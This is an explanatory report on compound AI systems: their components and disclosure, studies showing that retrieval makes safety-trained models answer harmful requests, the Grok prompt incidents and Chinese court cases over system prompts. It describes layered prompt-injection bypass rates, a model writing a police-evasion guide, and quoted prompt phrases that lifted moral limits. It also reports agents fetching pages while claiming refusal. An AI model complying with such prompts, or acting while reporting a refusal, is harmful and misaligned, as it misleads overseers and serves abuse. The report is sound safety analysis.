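# Disclosing the Components of Compound AI Systems Beyond the Base Model

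## What a deployed AI system contains besides its model

A compound AI system is a product that combines one or more AI models with other parts, such as document search, database connections and filters. It is built around a base model, a trained neural network from a family such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. Each part is a component, meaning that it can be changed or supplied separately. If the operator, the company that runs the product, swaps the documents, rewords the instructions or loosens a filter, the product will behave differently even though the model is the same.

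Schiestle and Imbrie (2025), in *AI System-to-Model Innovation*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), observe that governments have concentrated on the capabilities of the most advanced models, for instance by setting regulatory thresholds based on the computing power used in training. This leaves open whether scrutiny of models misses risks that arise in other parts of a system, and what makers and operators should have to disclose about those parts.

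### A customer's request, step by step

Suppose a home insurer runs a claims assistant on its website. A customer writes that a water heater burst overnight, asks whether the policy covers the kitchen floor, and asks the assistant to open a claim. This hypothetical assistant borrows from two documented designs. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use an assistant that answers an insurance officer's questions about claims, including one about a burst water heater. Bradley, Hastings and Ahmed (2026), in *Introducing Axlerod*, describe a working prototype that helps independent insurance agents look up policies at Safety Insurance, a regional carrier in the north-eastern United States.

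Both of those serve staff or agents. Assistants for customers also exist but are less mature. EIOPA (2026), the European Union's insurance and pensions supervisor, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds were using generative AI, mostly at the proof-of-concept stage. Customer-facing applications made up 36% of the uses they reported. Some chatbots that give claims information are already in service, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026).

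The customer's message first reaches the orchestration layer, also called a scaffold or harness. This software assembles the model's input, calls models and tools in order, and handles the results. The insurer's developers usually write it, often on top of an open-source framework. Bradley and colleagues wrote a small framework for Axlerod and added a ready-made gateway, LiteLLM, which translates requests into the format that Google's servers accept and manages the login. Every request to the model passes through the gateway, though customers never notice it.

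The orchestration layer runs the message through an input filter before the model receives anything. A filter is a classifier or rule that checks inputs or outputs and can block or change them. This one checks for abuse, personal data and prompt injection, text written to override the product's instructions. The insurer may get the filter from the model's provider, buy it from a security firm or build it, and normally decides how strict it is. Language is a common weak point. Darapaneni and colleagues warn that classifiers trained on English miss attacks in Hindi and in Hindi mixed with English.

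A router then selects the model that handles the request. The insurer might send a question about a claim number to a small, cheap model and a question about coverage to a larger one. It can write that rule itself or buy a service in which the provider does the routing. If it buys the service, it may not know which model answered a given customer.

Next, the orchestration layer builds the model's input, starting with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and comes before the user's message. The insurer might instruct the model to answer only from policy documents and never to promise a payment. Its product team writes these instructions in ordinary language and can edit them in a minute without retraining the model.

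The model's training data did not include this customer's policy, so the assistant needs retrieval, or RAG (retrieval-augmented generation), which fetches documents and places them in the model's input so that it can answer from them. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The operator cuts its documents into short chunks, and an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. The embedding model also turns the customer's question into a vector. The software then finds the few chunks whose vectors are closest in direction to the question's and adds them to the input.

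The insurer supplies the documents, while the embedding model and the database often come from other firms. Errors can occur before the model generates any text. The search may miss the clause that excludes burst water heaters, perhaps because chunking split it in two, and the model then answers faithfully from incomplete text. The search may also return another customer's file, since similarity doesn't depend on who is asking. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend attaching access rights to every chunk or keeping restricted documents in separate collections. They consider filtering the results afterwards insufficient, because the database has already released the text by then.

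The base model receives all this as one long text, together with the customer's message and a description of the available tools. Its developer trains it and often hosts it, and the operator chooses a provider and a version. Bradley and colleagues started with Llama 3.1, which they could run on the insurer's own hardware, and later moved to Gemini 2.5 Pro on Google's servers. The provider of a hosted model can also update it without telling the operator.

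To open a claim, the assistant needs a tool, an outside function or service that the model can call. The model only produces a structured request that names the tool and fills in the details. The orchestration layer then runs the function and adds the result to the model's input. Axlerod's three tools only look up information in a database of about 730,000 policies and in the company's manuals. A tool that opens claims also writes to the insurer's records, so a mistake stays there after the conversation ends. Tools can come from an MCP server, a program that offers tools to AI systems through the Model Context Protocol, a common connection standard. The insurer might write its own server, get one from its claims-software vendor or install one that a stranger has published.

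An output filter checks the draft answer before the customer receives it, for example for personal data or for statements that the retrieved documents do not support. Darapaneni and colleagues simulated how such layers add up, using detection rates that they chose for illustration. When an injection arrives in the user's own message, 40% of attempts get past the model alone, and 6% get past the model and the input and output filters. The input filter does little against injections hidden in retrieved documents, because it runs before retrieval. Of these attempts, 80% get past the model alone, 76% get past the model and the input filter, and 42% get past the model and both filters. All attempts to retrieve documents that the user has no right to see pass these layers, and only access control on the documents stops them. The two filters together also block 4.9% of legitimate requests. These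 numbers do not measure a real product, and they assume that the layers fail independently, which filters built on the same model family do not. In a real assistant, too, a filter's effect depends on its position, because it can only stop content that passes through it.

The assistant may also keep a cache of earlier answers to save money. A later customer with a similar question could then receive an answer written for someone else, or one based on a document the insurer has since withdrawn.

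Finally, the orchestration layer writes a log. Ordinary performance monitoring might record that the request took 1.8 seconds and used 3,100 tokens (fragments of words), which helps little if the customer later disputes the answer. Darapaneni and colleagues propose that the operator also record the version of the document collection, each retrieved chunk, the versions of the model and the system prompt, the filters' results, and any tool call with the permission that allowed it. An investigator can then separate retrieval errors from model errors by checking whether the retrieved text contained what the answer needed and whether the answer followed from it. On 600 simulated wrong answers with known causes, this rule attributed 306 to retrieval and 260 to the model, left 34 undecided, and matched the true cause 91% of the time. The insurer keeps the log, and outsiders normally have no access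 to it.

### Where the model ends and the system begins

Chen and colleagues trace the name "compound AI system" to a February 2024 post from Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research (BAIR), a group at the University of California. According to the post, developers were increasingly getting better results from such systems than from a model alone. As Schiestle and Imbrie report, the BAIR researchers also pointed out that engineers can improve a system without retraining and connect it to new sources. This makes the product harder to evaluate, since the version in use next month may differ from the one evaluators tested.

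Schiestle and Imbrie count operations that a model learned in a single training routine as part of the model, and operations on the data outside that routine as part of the system. Even a template that rewrites the user's question therefore makes a compound system, so the definition covers much more than retrieval. According to DLA Piper, only 38% of insurers in the European survey used retrieval, although Darapaneni and colleagues describe it as the architecture of nearly every enterprise deployment. Another 27% used neither retrieval nor fine-tuning (further training on their own data). Under Schiestle and Imbrie's definition, an insurer in that last group still runs a compound system if it adds its own instructions to a purchased model.

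The training test also distinguishes routers from the similar gating mechanism in a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some parts of the network for each input. The gate is part of the model if the developer trained it together with the experts. A router is separate software that chooses among separately trained models, so it is part of the system rather than of any one model.

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, draw a similar boundary from a regulatory perspective. They screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 policy, standards and technical documents, and found 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term and 43 of a model. Many of these definitions blur the distinction between the two. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them, and that a system consists of one or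 more models, an interface to the outside world, and the configuration that connects these and any additional components.

Most components of the claims assistant are easy to sort by that rule. The system prompt and the document collection contain no trained parameters, so they are not part of the model, even though the system prompt influences every answer. A small trained adapter attached to the base model does count as part of the model. Filters are harder to sort. A list of forbidden words is not a model, but many filters are trained classifiers with their own parameters, and Sun and colleagues say only that such a filter counts in some cases. It seems most natural to treat a trained filter as a second model within the same system.

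The boundary between model and system can affect who is held responsible for harm. In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court faulted the system's developers rather than the underlying model because system-level components had elicited the output.

### Changing the system instead of the model

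Some improvements can be made either in the model or in the system around it. Schiestle and Imbrie give the example of a car that must detect objects with cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging). The manufacturer can train a separate network for each sensor and combine their predictions, which makes a compound system, or it can train one network on all the signals. For detecting objects, the two approaches can be direct substitutes.

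Features can also move from the surrounding system into the model. Users of language models found that they got better answers if the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, which changed the system but not the model. OpenAI later used reinforcement learning to train the same behaviour into its o1 model, making the special prompt unnecessary. Safeguards have moved into the model in the same way. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety first steered models with separately computed vectors applied while the model was running, then used the idea in training to make a model interrupt its own harmful outputs.

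Schiestle and Imbrie want American policy to support the people who build systems, but their argument also matters for safety, because if a prompt or tool can supply an ability that the model lacks, testing the model alone will understate what the product can do. They cite the US and UK AI Safety Institutes' evaluations of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. On biological research tasks, system-level tests showed capabilities above human expert baselines, while model-level tests did not. That model is now old, and one result in one field isn't enough to estimate the usual size of the gap, but it shows that the choice of what to test can reverse the finding.

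A full system-level test evaluates the assembled product as deployed. Bradley and colleagues came close to this by asking their prototype 1,200 questions, of which it answered 93.18% correctly. Its accuracy was lowest, at 80.7%, when it had to find the right policy number, mostly because many policyholders have common names. A benchmark run on Gemini alone could not have revealed this problem, because it came from the insurer's own records.

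### Model cards, system cards and bills of materials

A model card is a published document in which a developer describes a trained model, its tests and its limits. A system card does the same for a whole product, including the safeguards around the model. According to Sun and colleagues, OpenAI issued a model card for GPT-3 and switched to system cards with GPT-4 in 2023, and Anthropic made the same switch with Claude 3.7 in 2025. Google DeepMind kept the title "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, although that document also covers product-level safety filtering, so the title alone does not show which kind of document it is. In every case the developer describes its own product. It does not know the insurer's system prompt, policy documents or claims tool, so the card includes none of them.

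A software bill of materials (SBOM), a tool from ordinary software engineering, is a machine-readable list of a program's components and their dependencies, the further packages each component needs to run. When a flaw turns up in a widely used package, a company with accurate SBOMs can search them to find which of its products are affected. US federal policy has promoted the practice since 2021. An SBOM for the claims assistant would list the gateway and the web framework, with their versions, but ordinarily not the system prompt, the document collection or a model running on someone else's servers. Extended lists that add AI parts such as models and datasets are called AIBOMs, or "SBOM for AI" in the G7's version.

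## Retrieval experiments in which safe models gave unsafe answers

Companies usually add retrieval to make a model's answers more reliable, because the model can then work from documents the company has chosen. But a model that refuses harmful requests can still give unsafe answers when it is given documents that contain nothing harmful. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, found this in most of the models they tested.

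### Eleven models and one encyclopedia

An and colleagues at Bloomberg, the University of Maryland and Johns Hopkins University collected 5,592 harmful questions from safety benchmarks. The questions cover 16 risk categories, including malware, fraud and unauthorised legal advice. They asked eleven models these questions, from small open models such as Meta's Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

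The document collection was English Wikipedia, split into about 20.5 million passages. For each question, a search program called BM25 picked the five passages that ranked highest based on the words they shared with the question. The claims assistant's search compares vectors instead.

Each model answered every question in three settings. In the first, it received no documents and was told to use only its own knowledge. In the second, it received the five passages and was told to use only those. In the third, it could use both the passages and its own knowledge. The two retrieval settings gave nearly the same results, so the figures here come from the second setting.

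Llama Guard 2, Meta's content safety classifier, labeled the answers as safe or unsafe. Its labels matched those of another automated judge in 85% of cases, so the percentages contain some error. The error may be larger with retrieval, since a short refusal is probably easier to classify than a long answer drawn from documents.

Eight of the eleven models gave many more unsafe answers with retrieval. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, or from about 17 questions to about 514. Its unsafe answers fell into 7 of the 16 categories without documents and all 16 with them.

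### Most unsafe answers followed safe passages

Harmful passages could have caused the increase. Wikipedia describes famous malware, for example, and a model could use such an article to answer a request for new malware. An and colleagues therefore had two models check whether the retrieved passages contained a harmful answer to the question, and corrected false alarms by hand. They counted a set of five passages as unsafe if at least one passage contained such an answer. By this standard, 5.3% of the sets were unsafe.

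Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 7.9% of the questions with safe sets and to 31.5% of those with unsafe sets. Weighting each rate by how often it applied gives the overall figure:

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% = 7.48% + 1.67% ≈ 9.2%

An unsafe set was about four times as likely as a safe set to lead to an unsafe answer, but unsafe sets were rare, and 81.8% of the unsafe answers followed safe sets. If the operator had removed every harmful passage, and the affected questions had then led to unsafe answers at the same rate as the others, the overall unsafe rate would have fallen only from 9.2% to 7.9%.

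An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that followed safe passages and noticed two patterns. Sometimes the model repurposed harmless information. For example, when asked for a politician's speech that would mislead the public about climate change, it drew on a document that explained climate denial and how to counter it. In other cases the model added harmful material from its own training, even though it had been instructed to use only the documents.

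Both patterns appear in Llama-3-8B's response to a request for a guide to escaping the police in a car chase. The model refused when it had no documents, but wrote the guide when given five harmless passages, one of them about Second World War fighter planes. Most of the guide's points came from the model's own knowledge. The one point it took from the passages was a recommendation that the fleeing driver use GPS trackers, which makes no sense because police use them to follow cars. The guide also suggested surrendering. An answer labeled "unsafe" therefore complies with the request but may be of little use to a criminal.

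The researchers suspect that safety training is the cause. Developers mostly train models to refuse harmful questions asked on their own, and those refusals may not carry over to retrieval prompts, which ask the model to summarise sources. The study didn't test this explanation directly, but it did show that a single passage can change a model's behaviour and that more passages tend to make it worse.

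*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with agents, systems that decide for themselves when to search. A small Llama 3.2 model refused 82% of one set of harmful requests on its own and 65% with Wikipedia search. Most of the decline came with the first document, and a more accurate search did not restore the refusals. Web search did not significantly change the safety scores on 250 harmless prompts, so the problem seems to arise mainly when a user asks for something harmful.

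*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes agents that retrieve records of their own past tasks. When a new task was sensitive, some records that were harmless in themselves changed the agents' responses from safe to unsafe.

### Separating the harmful answer from its topic

In An and colleagues' experiment, the search program chose the passages, so the researchers could not control how closely the passages matched each question. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) removed the search program and supplied the documents directly. They wrote their test with a Claude model, which read Wikipedia articles and generated harmful questions those articles could answer. The version they used has 346 questions.

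Five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered each question under four conditions: with no documents, with the article that contained the answer, with articles on the same topic that lacked it, and with harmless articles on unrelated subjects such as birds and gardening.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser measured accuracy and harmfulness separately. Claude Opus 4.7 judged a response accurate if it gave the specific information in a reference answer. A response counted as harmful if at least two of three safety classifiers flagged it. The two measures can differ because the classifiers did not flag some accurate responses that read like historical description, and a response can be dangerous without matching the reference. The table gives only accuracy.

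| Model | No documents | Article with the answer | Related articles | Unrelated articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The share of responses judged harmful was generally lower than accuracy. Averaged over all models and conditions, the classifiers flagged 17.4% of responses as harmful. They often disagreed about individual answers, but the overall trends were similar across classifiers.

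For all five models, harmfulness was highest when the article contained the answer and lowest when the articles were unrelated. A long input alone is therefore not enough to make a model unsafe. But the safety seen with unrelated articles is partly superficial, because the prompt told the models to use only the documents, and many replied that the documents lacked the information. A model that declines for this reason may well answer when given an article that contains the information.

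An and colleagues had seen a similar effect with Gemma-7B, which seemed almost unaffected by retrieval. But the model was poor at using documents, and it refused 22.2% of harmless questions even though the passages contained the answers.

Related articles had mixed effects on harmfulness. Gemma, Llama and Ministral returned to roughly their level without documents, or below it. Phi-4 was slightly more harmful but still very safe, while Qwen became clearly more harmful. Qwen's accuracy rose only from 15.9% to 17.3%, which suggests that much of the additional harmful material was not the expected answer. In one case, Qwen refused to explain how to disperse a chemical agent when it had no documents. Given related articles, it answered that they lacked the details and then offered general steps from its own knowledge.

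This only partly confirms An and colleagues' result. They found that harmless passages made most of their models less safe, while Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that related articles that didn't contain the answer clearly did so for one model in five. The choice of questions may explain some of the difference. An and colleagues included requests for guides and speeches, which a model can write from general knowledge once it starts to comply. Indira Saravanan and Fraser excluded requests to generate harmful content and mostly asked for specific facts, which a model cannot provide if it never learned them.

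A study of web pages also suggests that the topic of retrieved text matters. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave eight open models a harmful request together with a page to fetch. The share of harmful responses rose from 28.7% without a page to 47.1% with one. On a five-point scale, average harmfulness was 1.80 without a page, 1.72 with an unrelated page and 2.25 with a relevant page that argued against the harmful act. One model refused to write a bomb threat, but wrote a detailed one after fetching a fire warden's page about evacuation and reporting.

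Together, the studies show that a safe model can give unsafe answers even when the documents it retrieves are safe, but whether it does depends on the model and the request.

### How well model tests predicted the result

Testing models alone is often enough for a company that only wants to choose the safer of two. In An and colleagues' experiment, most of the safest models without documents were still among the safest with them, and the three least safe kept the same order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results barely changed. Indira Saravanan and Fraser likewise found Phi-4 the safest of their five models and Llama-3.1 the second safest, both with and without retrieval.

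But the ranking is a poor measure of the amount of risk. The next table applies the weighting above to An and colleagues' figures for five models.

| Model | No documents | Safe passages | Unsafe passages | All passages (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% | 12.8% |
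| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% | 37.1% |

Without documents, three of these models each give unsafe answers 0.3% of the time. With retrieval, the two Llama models do so about nine times as often as Claude. A buyer who compared the three only on the test without documents would have had no reason to prefer one over the others.

Retrieval can also change how models rank on safety. Of the models Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested, Qwen-2.5-7B was the third safest on its own, but the least safe when it received either the article with the answer or related articles.

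Testing a model alone can also exaggerate a risk. An and colleagues used automated methods to find jailbreaks, strings of text that make a model answer questions it would otherwise refuse. Most of the jailbreaks that worked on Llama-3-8B alone failed once the prompt contained retrieved passages. A company that tested only the model would have worried about jailbreaks that seldom worked on its product and missed questions that drew unsafe answers without a jailbreak.

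### Newer models and search agents

All of these models are old or small by the standards of late 2026. Indira Saravanan and Fraser did not test commercial models because their questions would have violated the providers' terms of service. Size alone does not seem to solve the problem. Yu and colleagues tested Gemma models from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters and found that larger models were generally safer, but retrieval weakened safety at every size.

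Nawal and colleagues also tested six closed models. Pages arguing against the harmful act raised average harmfulness by only 0.07 points for Claude Sonnet and o4-mini, and by 0.09 for GPT-4. They raised it by 0.61 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, more than the open models' average of 0.45. Strong safety training can apparently limit the effect, but commercial models don't always resist it.

Deep research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write a report, show larger changes. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) put 2,400 hazardous scientific questions to 31 systems. OpenAI's o3 refused 82.2% of them, while o3 Deep Research refused 45.0%. DeepSeek-R1 refused 53.7% alone and 12.1% inside WebThinker, an open-source research framework. *SciHazard* also scored each response for harm, combining the severity of the question, whether the system refused, and how usable and novel the information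 was. The agents' average score was 32.3% higher than that of the ordinary models.

Li and colleagues compared whole products, so search was not the only difference. The agents also had other instructions and planning software, and the commercial ones may have had additional training. Some results did not fit the general pattern. Gemini Deep Research refused slightly more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro (63.1% against 58.0%), but the answers it gave scored 29.2% higher for harm. Qwen3.5-35B scored 0.98 alone, 1.12 in WebThinker and 0.66 in DeerFlow, another open-source framework. The DeerFlow version was safer partly because it was less useful, refusing 88.3% of harmless questions.

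*SafeSearch* (2025) describes a training method that rewards a model for issuing safe search queries. The method cut harmful output from small search agents by more than 90% compared with agents trained only to be useful.

None of these studies repeats An and colleagues' controlled comparison on the strongest current models, so the size of the effect in those models is unknown. It may be small in models trained to search safely.

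A search agent can also use a tool to act on a harmful request and then refuse the request in its written answer. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) recorded whether models fetched a web page when the user made a harmful request. Three closed models did so for 21% to 44% of the requests. Among seven small open models, 33.6% of the fetches came with a written refusal. An evaluator who read only the text would have counted these cases as refusals. Fetching a page does little harm in itself, but the same evaluator could miss a payment or a message, though the researchers did not test payment or messaging tools.

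### What a component list and a system test would each reveal

If An and colleagues' setup with Llama-3-8B had been a commercial product with a published list of components, outsiders would have learned that it combined this model with BM25 and a June 2024 copy of Wikipedia. They could then have told that the model's 0.3% score did not describe the product. Anyone with access to the collection could also have searched it for harmful articles. Such a search would matter most where the collection contains the answer to a dangerous question, since harmfulness was highest in that case for every model in RAG-Safety-Bench.

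The list would not have revealed the 9.2% figure, because every item on it looks acceptable. The model refuses nearly all harmful questions, and Wikipedia is a public encyclopedia. Replacing Llama with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would change one name on the list and leave the model's test score the same, but it would make the product far safer.

The order of steps can also affect harmfulness. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, harmfulness averaged 2.66 when a model fetched the page in response to the harmful request, and 2.44 when it fetched the page first and received the request in the next turn. Both setups used the same model, tool and page, so a list of components would not distinguish them.

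Finding these differences requires running the assembled product. A tester would ask the same harmful questions with retrieval on and off, using the operator's documents and instructions, and record the tool calls as well as the text. The product's filters should also be running, since they may catch some unsafe answers.

The questions should suit the product. For the home insurer's claims assistant, a tester might ask how to exaggerate water damage without attracting attention. A model could turn the insurer's harmless guide to detecting fraud into advice for committing it, much as Llama-3-8B did with the police trackers. The result would apply only to the documents in the collection at the time, so publishing it would require identifying the version of the collection tested.

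## Instructions and orchestration that changed behaviour without a new model

An operator can alter a product's behaviour by editing the system prompt or the orchestration code, without changing its documents or its model. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had two public failures of this kind in 2025 with its chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X from the account @grok.

### Grok in May and July 2025

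An xAI statement reproduced by Neowin (2025) said that someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. The bot began posting about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa without citing research or sources. According to IT-Online, a South African technology site, xAI said the change had directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". The company published this explanation on 16 May and did not name the person responsible.

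The edit required no access to the model's parameters. The person who made it only had to get around xAI's review of prompt changes, and did so, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources.

Grok also questioned the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust. When The Decoder (2025) reported this, xAI had not said whether the 14 May edit was the cause. Outsiders could not work this out because xAI had not released the altered text.

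xAI promised additional checks on prompt edits and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code and its revision history, so that the public could comment on every change. Anthropic was already publishing prompts for its Claude apps.

The July failure began with a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, when xAI changed code that runs before the model receives its input. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI found that the update had unexpectedly brought back deprecated instructions, which affected how the bot interpreted users' posts. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* quotes several of these instructions, which described Grok as "not afraid to offend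 people who are politically correct" and directed it to reflect the "tone, context and language" of a post and to reply "just like a human".

Grok then praised Adolf Hitler, repeated conspiracy theories and antisemitic tropes, and called itself "MechaHitler". The faulty code was live for 16 hours. xAI froze the account on 8 July, although users could still chat with Grok privately, as Storyboard18 reported. Musk wrote the next day that the bot had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI later removed the old code, restructured the system around it and published the new prompt.

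None of the quoted instructions called for antisemitism. Matching the tone of a post is harmless when the post is friendly, but anyone can post on X, and some posts there are extremist. As in the retrieval experiments, the harm came from combining parts that a reviewer might have approved individually.

xAI blamed the prompt rather than the language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. This explains why Grok's behaviour changed that night, but not why the model went along with the instructions. A different model might have refused to imitate an extremist post. The explanation also rests on xAI's own investigation.

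About a week later, xAI reported two more faults, in its Grok 4 model. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, quoted the company's account. Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet and picked up a viral meme about "MechaHitler". When users asked what it thought, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject and matched its answer to that. In the first case, web search brought traces of the earlier failure back into the product after xAI had removed the cause. xAI edited the prompt to address both faults and posted the details on GitHub.

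### Whether publishing the prompts helped

By the time of the July failure, xAI had been publishing Grok's prompts for about seven weeks, but this does not seem to have helped anyone foresee the failure. A public repository contains the instructions that a company intends to use. According to xAI, the harmful instructions came from old code that it did not expect to affect the bot, so a reader of the current prompt would have had no reason to look for them.

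Publishing Grok's prompt only partly helped outsiders diagnose the problem. xAI later attributed the racist replies to the deprecated instructions, which outsiders could not have found without access to the company's internal code. They could reasonably have blamed changes to the prompt instead, because xAI reversed those changes after the replies, as The Decoder reported.

The May failure also shows that if the public copy of a prompt is separate from the live one, someone who bypasses the review can change the live prompt without changing the public copy. The repository is therefore reliable only if software automatically copies the live text into it.

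Even that would not have been enough in July. The orchestration layer can add text to the system prompt just before it calls the model, so the useful record is the complete set of instructions the model received. Without publishing anything, xAI could have compared this record with the approved version and triggered an alarm when they differed. The same check would catch an attacker who altered the instructions through a compromised software package.

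Even a complete and current prompt would not have shown how Grok would respond to an extremist post. Someone would have had to run the model with that prompt and such posts. Publishing the prompt lets outsiders with access to the same model run such tests, and it let them read xAI's corrections to Grok 4. Both benefits depend on the published text matching what the product uses.

### Who answers for a system prompt

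Chinese courts have had to decide whether people who write a system prompt are responsible for what the model generates. AlienChat let users chat with companion characters. Zhang (2026) reported in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*, for the business news service Yicai, that its developers connected it to language models from abroad in 2023 without a security assessment or registration.

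Police arrested the two developers in April 2024 after a user complained. By then the app had about 116,000 registered users, of whom about 24,000 paid, and had collected more than 3.63 million yuan in membership fees. These figures come from the first judgment, as reported in the Yangtse Evening Post (扬子晚报) article *国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026). Examiners sampled 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and classified 3,618 of them, or 29%, as obscene. All but nine of the users had at least one such chat.

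In September 2025, the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai sentenced one developer to four years in prison and the other to one and a half years. Court documents confirm Sun and colleagues' account of the developers' fault. *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (South China Morning Post, 2026) reports that the court found the two had written and modified system prompts to get around the model's ethical constraints. Because both defendants were app developers, the court did not have to decide how much blame a model's maker might deserve.

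The wording of the prompts mattered as evidence of intent. Zhang reports that they contained the phrases "explicit sexual content is allowed" and "can be unconstrained by morality, ethics, or law". The court also faulted AlienChat's review mechanism, which could not stop the obscene chats because it checked characters' background stories but did not substantively review users' messages or the model's replies.

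The defence disputed the cause on appeal. Zhou Xiaoyang, a lawyer for one of the developers, told the South China Morning Post that the edits were meant to make the model more intelligent and better at meeting users' emotional needs. Zhou also argued that the foreign models were prone to pornographic replies at the time and that the users had steered the conversations. Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, questioned the conviction on the grounds that the developers had supplied a tool and at most helped users to generate the content, and that prosecutors had not charged the users.

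The appeal judges adjourned the case in January 2026 to consider expert evidence. In May they heard a court-chosen expert, mainly on whether the model had obvious defects, according to 网易's *大量用户跟AI聊天内容“涉黄”，App开发者、运营者被判刑* (2026), a Southern Metropolis Daily report on the NetEase portal. On 3 December 2026 the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court left both sentences unchanged. 刘 (2026) reported for The Beijing News, in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判*, that the court widened the offence from producing obscene material for profit to producing and disseminating it. News reports of the ruling did not explain how the judges weighed the evidence about the model.

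A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, addressed the question of cause more directly. The Legal Daily (法治日报) article *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) describes six people who rewrote system prompts to override a model's restrictions, wrote character descriptions that led into sexual scenes, and added an image generator. Their service produced more than 370,000 still images. Examiners sampled 12,500 and classified more than 9,000 of those as obscene.

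The defendants pointed out that users had chosen the characters and typed the requests. The court replied that users could act only within the framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants therefore had substantive control over the output. It found a direct causal link between the defendants' work and the obscene content. The six defendants received sentences ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and none appealed.

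This reasoning suits developers who set out to break a model's restrictions. It is harder to apply when those who control the prompt may not have foreseen its effect, as in Grok's July failure, when the company activated old instructions by accident, or when an operator's ordinary instructions happen to weaken a model's refusals.

### Separating the prompt's effect from the model's

Zhou asked the appeal court for an experiment to test whether identical prompts would necessarily lead to pornographic content. That test is too strict, since a prompt can be a major cause without having the same effect every time. Comparing how often obscene replies occur under different conditions would be more informative.

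Testers could run the same scripted conversations on AlienChat's model, once with the app's prompt and once with a neutral one. If obscene replies were common with AlienChat's prompt and rare with the neutral one, the prompt would account for most of the difference. If they were common with both, the defence would have a stronger argument that the model was responsible. Repeating the test with a second model would show whether the prompt had exploited a weakness specific to the first. Some scripts would need to feature a user who does not ask for sexual content, to separate the prompt's influence from the user's.

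The 29% figure cannot replace this comparison because it comes from chats in the finished product, and there is no matching figure for the same model under other instructions. The examiners also sampled only paying users, who may have used the app differently from non-paying users.

Researchers can apply the same method to orchestration software by keeping the model fixed and changing the framework. *SciHazard* reports results for Qwen3.5-35B in two research frameworks, and the harm score in one was 1.7 times the score in the other. This comparison covers only one model on one benchmark, so it cannot establish how large the effect usually is.

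### Six weeks of complaints about Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, which reads and edits a user's files and runs commands. For about six weeks in March and April 2026, users complained that it had become worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the product, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). The model weights did not change, nor did the API through which other companies' software calls the models directly.

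| Change | In effect (2026) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits, but users found the agent less intelligent |
| Faulty caching update | 26 March to 10 April | The agent lost its earlier reasoning during a session and used up users' allowances faster |
| Prompt instruction limiting text between tool calls to 25 words | 16 to 20 April | Lower coding quality |

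The reasoning effort setting controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Anthropic lowered it because some users faced very long waits. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's internal tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks and much shorter waits. Users did not think this was a good trade. An average over many tasks can hide a large loss on a few difficult ones, where programmers may most need help, though Anthropic's results do not show that this happened here.

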